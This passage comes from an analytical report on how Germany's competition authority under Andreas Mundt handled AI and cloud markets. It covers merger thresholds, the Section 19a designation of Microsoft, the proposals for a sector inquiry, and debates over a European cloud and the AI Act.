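In November 2024, Mundt proposed lowering the transaction value threshold from €400 million to €300 million and counting a target's possible or future activities in Germany as well as its current ones. The lower threshold would bring in cheaper deals, but it would have made no difference to either Microsoft deal, because both already met the existing one. The second change addressed the obstacle in those cases, which was that the targets had too little current activity in Germany.

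Mundt was sceptical about call-in powers, which some authorities can use even after a deal is complete. Italy and Sweden had introduced them, but he thought such powers created the legal uncertainty that merger control normally tries to avoid, according to Noerr. He preferred the threshold, under which companies had brought roughly 130 cases since its introduction, mostly in technology and pharmaceuticals. In January 2025 he conceded to GCR that "we may still miss some deals" and spoke of seeking only "slight improvements".

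He seems to have become more open to the idea later. According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, he has suggested an additional call-in system based on clear thresholds as one way to make the law more certain. Clear thresholds would meet much of his earlier objection, so this is a smaller change than it may seem.

The government's bill for the 12th amendment to the competition act takes up only one of these ideas, the one about future activities. It keeps the €400 million threshold and creates no general call-in power. The government cites both Microsoft deals as examples of why the change is necessary. The Monopolies Commission, an independent advisory body, had gone further and suggested dropping the requirement of German operations altogether, or at least counting expected activity.

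It is doubtful that the new wording would have caught the two deals. Forecasts normally cover two years at most, and a merely theoretical entry into the German market is not enough. A two-year forecast from Microsoft's first investment in 2019 would have ended in 2021, well before OpenAI's German operations became substantial. For a forecast starting in 2021, the office would have had to predict ChatGPT's success before the product existed. The bill's explanatory notes allow longer forecasts in exceptional cases, usually of no more than three to five years, but still require solid evidence.

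Inflection fits the new rule better because Pi was already on the market, and the notes describe digital products developed abroad for users worldwide as a typical case. Under the notes, the office can also consider what the buyer is likely to supply in Germany after the merger. Even so, the office would have had to expect the business to be substantially active in Germany, although its chatbot was struggling to keep users.

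The courts may narrow the gap without the bill. In a June 2025 ruling on Meta's purchase of Kustomer, a maker of customer-service software, the Federal Court of Justice held that the existing threshold excludes only targets with marginal activity in Germany. The possibility of using data about German customers can be enough to establish a connection to Germany. Both Microsoft reviews predate the ruling, and Chambers points out that it leaves open how to judge companies whose link to Germany does not involve data.

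Business groups and their lawyers object that the amendment would add to the uncertainty. *12th Amendment to the German Act against Restraints of Competition*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, asks when expected activity is concrete enough to count. *12. Amendment to the German Act Against Restraints of Competition (GWB)*, from the industry federation BDI, complains of new uncertainties. The government has promised that the office will publish revised guidance by the end of July 2027. It also says it knows of no case since 2017 in which the threshold stopped founders from selling their start-up.

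To limit the burden, the bill offers companies a short preliminary procedure for deals caught by the transaction value threshold. For a fee of no more than €2,500, they can submit a few details about the businesses, how their activities overlap and why they want to merge. If the office does not ask for a full notification within two weeks, the deal counts as cleared. The office should ask for one unless an in-depth review is obviously unnecessary. The procedure is voluntary, as the office had requested, so companies that expect a difficult review can go straight to a full notification.

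The office can still use the ban on abuse of dominance against deals that escape merger control. The European Court of Justice confirmed in its Towercast judgment that authorities can do this when a merger falls below the thresholds. The academics writing for Wolters Kluwer see this as a potentially important tool against acqui-hires, but it works only if the buyer is already dominant. It also lets an authority intervene after the deal is done, a risk that Mundt disliked in call-in powers. The bill sets no time limit for such cases, which CMS counts among the bill's main sources of uncertainty for companies.

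## What did Mundt want done, and did his office act early?

Mundt wanted competition authorities to identify possible abuses in AI markets early and keep those markets open. He called this essential in June 2025, according to MLex's *AI markets must stay open in view of Big Tech's clout* (2025). The urgency comes from what economists call tipping. A digital product that gains users also gains data and partners, which attract more users, until nearly everyone depends on one supplier. An authority can still forbid an abuse after that, but the rivals it wanted to protect may already be gone.

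His office's best example of early action is its case on Google's services for cars. Google offered carmakers its maps, app store and voice assistant for dashboard screens only as a bundle. In April 2025 it committed to license each service separately. The federal government's review of Section 19a, *Bericht gemäß § 19a Absatz 4 des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (Bundesregierung, 2026), credits the office with acting just before this market tipped. Nobody can prove that it would have tipped, and a government reviewing its own country's law has some reason to be generous. Still, the office removed a specific restriction while carmakers had other options.

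Mundt was much less ready to act on AI in June 2024. At the press conference where he predicted closed ecosystems, he said that breaking them up was essential, but that authorities were on a "learning curve" and still mainly defining the risks. Börsen-Zeitung reported that no authority had yet opened proceedings on the matter. Mundt saw no need for new tools against abuse in a digital economy dominated by AI. He didn't object to new rules in general, since he asked legislators for clearer pricing rules in district heating, where customers can't switch supplier. He apparently thought that his office had the powers it needed for AI but didn't yet know enough to use them.

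### The Microsoft designation

On 30 September 2024 the Bundeskartellamt designated Microsoft under Section 19a, the closest it has come to a formal finding about power in AI. In *Microsoft also subject to extended abuse control pursuant to Section 19a GWB* (2024), it said Microsoft repeatedly uses established products to enter new markets. Microsoft has dominated PC operating systems for years with Windows, has a very strong position in office software, and quickly built another in video meetings with Teams.

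The office saw AI as part of the same pattern. Microsoft has put its Copilot assistant into many of its products and is one of the two leading cloud providers, along with Amazon. Its strength in the cloud lets it partner with innovative AI developers, sell their models through Azure and build them into its own software. The office's example was Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, which it had been unable to review as a merger but could now use as evidence of Microsoft's power.

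The designation covers all of Microsoft. At the time, the DMA's duties applied only to Windows and the LinkedIn network, and Mundt said his office could now stop anti-competitive practices that the DMA did not cover. Azure and Copilot were the obvious candidates for such action.

But the designation did not prohibit anything by itself. The office would next have had to act against a particular practice, such as a contract term that penalises customers for leaving Azure, and it said it had not decided whether to do so. Three months later GCR asked Mundt whether he would tackle Microsoft's conduct in the cloud. He announced no case, but said that the office had examined cloud services thoroughly for the designation and that it was "no secret" that competition agencies, including his own, were looking into the subject.

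The European Commission may close the gap in the DMA itself. In June 2026, after a first examination, it was considering stricter rules for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Brüssel erwägt strengere Regeln für Cloud-Dienste von Amazon und Microsoft*. ntv's *EU nimmt Cloud-Dienste von Amazon und Microsoft ins Visier* (2026) went further, describing the two as becoming gatekeepers, the DMA's term for companies with special duties. If that happens, the duties will apply across the EU, and the German designation will matter less for the cloud.

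### Has any Section 19a case dealt with AI?

The office has opened four proceedings against specific practices under Section 19a and moved three older abuse cases onto the same legal basis, according to the German government. Google settled three of the seven by changing its conduct or promising to. In a fourth, Meta dropped a plan to require every buyer of its Quest 2 virtual-reality headset to have a Facebook account. The other three were still open when the government compiled its figures, including those on Amazon's price controls and Apple's rules on app tracking.

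None of the cases the government describes is about generative AI or cloud computing. The car case comes closest, because the bundle included a voice assistant, but the service carmakers most wanted was Google Maps. The government mentions AI only as a future use of Section 19a, and expects the section's flexibility to be an advantage there.

Later developments have not changed this. Amazon appealed against the office's ban on its price controls, and in August 2026 the office accepted Apple's changes to the consent prompts that apps show, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Benachteiligung von Drittanbieter-Apps*. Nicolas, citing the office's annual report of June 2026, writes that the office was watching companies that pool data to train AI models, but he lists no AI case among its main proceedings. Only osna.fm, in its summary of Mundt's remarks on cloud lock-in, mentions "ongoing investigations"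 into AI. It names no company or practice, so these may only be market monitoring.

The office did make some preparations. In May 2025 it reorganised its divisions and put artificial intelligence in the same one as cloud computing, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *Current contents of the Federal Cartel Office* (2025). A complaint about an AI product bundled with a cloud service would therefore reach a team that knows both markets.

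Completed proceedings against specific practices under Section 19a lasted two years and two months on average, compared with eight years and seven months for the Facebook data case, including the time in court. Even if the office had opened a case against Microsoft on the day of the designation, a case of average length would have lasted until the end of November 2026, when Mundt was preparing to retire.

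### The expert meeting of June 2025

In June 2025 the office invited an expert group to discuss AI and competition. The members came from business and academia, according to Nicolas, while Noerr's *Private enforcement against digital companies in Germany on the rise* (2026) calls them "selected stakeholders". Neither names them, so it is hard to tell how many worked for the hyperscalers or for their competitors.

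The agenda closely followed Mundt's value chain. According to *AI and competition law* (2025), a commentary by the British law firm Shoosmiths, the group discussed the difficulties of competing with the large cloud providers, competition between foundation models, data as a barrier to entry, cooperation between AI and cloud companies, and applications for businesses and consumers.

According to MLex, the office warned publicly that smaller competitors could come to depend on Big Tech for cloud services and data, and said it was monitoring the field closely. It did not single out a company or practice, or announce a next step.

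Some other competition authorities started earlier. France's authority published a study of the cloud market in June 2023 and one of generative AI a year later, according to the G7's *2025 compendium of approaches to improving competition in digital markets* (2025). The European Commission also asked for contributions on generative AI and held a workshop in June 2024. Germany's expert meeting came a year after the French AI study and the Commission's workshop, and did not produce a comparable study.

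The UK authority had published little on AI in general for over a year, but in July 2025 it set out what it might require of Google in search. Shoosmiths mentions screens where people choose a search service, possibly with AI assistants among the options, and more control for publishers over how Google uses their content in its AI answers. These plans depended on the authority first designating Google, but they were far more concrete than anything the German office had proposed for AI.

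### The request for a sector inquiry

Foxglove, a British campaign group, and 13 other organisations asked the office to open a sector inquiry into AI and the cloud. They argued that Big Tech would come to dominate generative AI because developers have to rent computing power from its data centres. Foxglove's *Germany competition regulator says its "crucial to identify potential abuses"*, an undated announcement, lists three possible remedies:

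- splitting the cloud businesses off from Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet
- separating the ownership of foundation models from platforms such as Azure
- requiring developers to make generative AI accessible on all of Big Tech's platforms.

The first would address the conflict of interest directly. An independent Azure would have no assistant of its own to favour, but it would still be one of three very large clouds, and its customers would find it just as hard to leave. The second would affect Google most, because Google develops its own models, and it could also stop cloud companies from buying shares in AI developers. Interoperability is the mildest of the three, but a small developer might struggle to support every platform, so the duty would have to fall mainly on the platforms.

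The office largely accepted the diagnosis. It told the German press that it was "crucial now to identify potential abuses at an early stage", which is almost exactly what it said after the expert meeting. It did not promise an inquiry, and none appears in Nicolas's account of the June 2026 annual report.

Mundt had already told GCR in January 2025 why he would use the new powers that follow a sector inquiry sparingly. He intended them for complex sectors with few suppliers, such as fuel and waste, where companies might be coordinating tacitly or where a strong company had escaped merger control. He also called the procedure "extremely resource-intensive", because companies can challenge the findings twice before a decision becomes final. The court dispute that halted the fuel case has since shown that his caution was justified.

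Mundt thought structural remedies for Google could help, and he welcomed the US Justice Department's proposal to make it sell the Chrome browser. But he said his office would not be the one to break Google up. He thought that in Europe this would take an agency as large as the European Commission, with the support of the member states.

These are good reasons not to expect the office to split up Azure or Amazon Web Services. They don't really explain why it didn't hold an ordinary inquiry and publish a report, as it could before 2023 and still can. That would have taken staff and time, but it would have given the office facts about switching costs and contract terms that companies rarely disclose voluntarily.

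### Was it a mistake to wait?

Businesses are choosing cloud providers and AI assistants now, and many will find it hard to switch later. An authority that waits for clear proof of harm may get it only when the harm is difficult to reverse. The European Commission showed that an authority can start quickly when it opened its investigation into WhatsApp within about two months of Meta's decision to exclude rival AI providers. The Commission had a specific exclusion to examine, so it did not have to predict who would win in AI.

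On the other hand, predictions about AI have held up poorly. Küsters and Kullas expected OpenAI to keep its lead, a forecast they have since dropped. An authority that had restricted OpenAI on that basis might have weakened one of Google's most serious competitors. At a conference in 2025, AI businesspeople disagreed about whether Europe still had a chance, according to the Frankfurt School's *Tagungsbericht KI Regulierung 2025* (2025). Johannes Daxenberger of Summetix thought new openings could appear if the resources needed for AI became commodities. If he is right, lower prices may reduce the need for authorities to intervene, though compute is still far from being a commodity.

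How long an authority should wait depends largely on the remedy. If it makes Microsoft drop a contract term that keeps customers on Azure, and the term turns out to have been harmless, little is lost. But an authority that wrongly splits a company can hardly put it back together. The case for early action is therefore strongest for modest remedies in the cloud, where lock-in is an old and well-understood problem, and weakest for breaking up model developers.

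The office has been able to seek such remedies from Google and Amazon since 2022 and from Microsoft since 2024. It may have looked for abuse and found none it could prove in court, a result authorities seldom announce. But on the public record, it acted early only in preparing its powers and has not yet used them on AI.

### A European cloud

Mundt never thought that competition law could solve the problem alone. He told GCR that he would support a European cloud able to compete with the US hyperscalers, which he described as "an excellent piece of industrial policy". But he called the argument that Europe needs bigger companies, and therefore less merger control, "completely short-sighted". Unlike a merger of two existing clouds, a new one would add a competitor.

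He didn't say who should pay for it or why customers would switch. An expert panel, the Competition and AI Commission, tried to answer both questions. The governing parties had agreed in 2025 to set it up at the economics ministry, and its 15 members came from universities and from companies such as SAP, Siemens and Deutsche Telekom. They presented 20 recommendations on 28 April 2026, according to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's *Final meeting of the expert commission on AI and competition*.

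The Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz proposed in *KI, Wettbewerb & Wettbewerbsfähigkeit* (2026) that the state become an "anchor customer". Federal, state and local governments would pool their demand and guarantee to use European AI infrastructure, so that investors could count on some revenue before building data centres. The infrastructure would have to be technologically competitive and attractively priced, and eventually pay for itself.

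It isn't clear that the state may favour European suppliers in this way. heise online's *Commission Competition and AI* calls this a major political issue and reports that a consortium around Google had just challenged the award of a contract for a secure government cloud. Rolf Schumann, one of the panel's chairs, helps run Schwarz Digits, which sells cloud services and could gain from such purchases. Another chair, the competition lawyer Rupprecht Podszun, acknowledges that members' interests overlapped with the subject but sees nothing improper.

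The government's own conduct is mixed. In *Mit mehr Abhängigkeit digital souverän werden?* (2026), Markus Beckedahl, writing for the digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, criticises the government for courting Nvidia and Amazon at an investors' summit and for planning to have the German intelligence services use Google's cloud software. He considers it absurd to seek independence by becoming more dependent. More data centres in Germany could ease a shortage of compute, but they would not give customers another supplier if the same hyperscalers own them.

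### Capital for start-ups

Mundt also wanted an EU capital markets union, which would make it easier to invest across borders within the EU. In the Handelsblatt interview that osna.fm summarises, he argued that this would make it easier for European start-ups to raise money to compete with better-funded rivals. It would also help with the partnerships that worried him, because a developer that can get €500 million from European pension funds has less need to accept it from a cloud company that expects to become its supplier.

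The expert panel also proposed a state investment fund of about €300 billion for 2026 to 2035, modelled on those of Norway and Singapore and open to private money. That would be a much larger intervention than Mundt's, and politicians would be tempted to steer it, which is presumably why the panel insisted on independent management. Money alone would not be enough. Podszun writes that the big AI models come from the United States mainly because innovative companies there had bold strategies and outstanding research.

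### The AI Act and small firms

Mundt warned that the EU's AI Act could entrench the large companies, osna.fm reports. The act regulates AI according to risk, with the strictest duties for uses such as screening job applicants. Mundt compared it with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which he considered valuable in principle but harder on small firms than on large ones.

His reasoning is that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. Suppose a company has to spend €200,000 documenting and testing a product before selling it. A large company spreads that over millions of customers, but for a start-up with ten employees it may be the budget for two developers. The start-up may drop the product, or build it on a large company's model and rely on that company's lawyers.

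Supporters of the Act can reply that competition is not its main purpose. A Bundestag paper of July 2025 describes it as the first comprehensive and binding framework for AI in the whole EU market, and warns of risks to privacy and other fundamental rights if AI systems operate without adequate control. A job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejects is harmed just as much if a small company made the system.

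The Act may also help small firms, because one set of rules is cheaper to follow than 27, especially for a company without a legal department in each country. When the Bundestag was about to pass the German implementing law in June 2026, Susanne Dehmel of the digital industry association Bitkom welcomed the law, saying it would give companies that develop or use AI more legal certainty, according to Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026). The Act's heaviest duties for foundation models also apply only to the most powerful ones, which few small firms build. Mundt's objection is therefore more convincing for applications than for models.

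The expert panel mostly agreed with him. It wanted longer transition periods, different treatment for products sold to businesses and to consumers, and a pause in new EU digital laws until legislators have simplified the existing ones. It wanted to simplify the AI Act and GDPR, but it wanted the government to enforce competition law and the DMA consistently. Otherwise, large technology companies could use complaints about bureaucracy to weaken the rules meant to restrain them.

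### Does the office need more powers after all?

The panel asked for more competition rules than Mundt did in 2024. It recommended treating AI applications as a category of service under the DMA, designating powerful cloud providers even if they miss the usual numerical thresholds, and adapting the DMA's duties to both. An AI assistant with enough users would then have duties from the start. The panel also wanted closer scrutiny of AI partnerships, minority stakes and acqui-hires.

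Mundt's view of his powers seems to have changed, though not mainly because of AI. In January 2025 he told GCR he saw no need for fundamental changes to German competition law. He later urged the government, in a Politico interview, to strengthen the office's tools and let it examine mergers below the revenue thresholds, according to osna.fm's *Antitrust Chief Calls for Expanded Powers to Combat Price Fixing*.

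In August 2026, Mundt was still watching the "booming AI industry", along with online pricing and private-equity firms that buy up many small companies in one industry, according to *Inside Mundt's mission to keep Germany on top of competition challenges* (Crofts, 2026). He also hinted that new powers could help his office act against mergers and recover profits gained through abuse.
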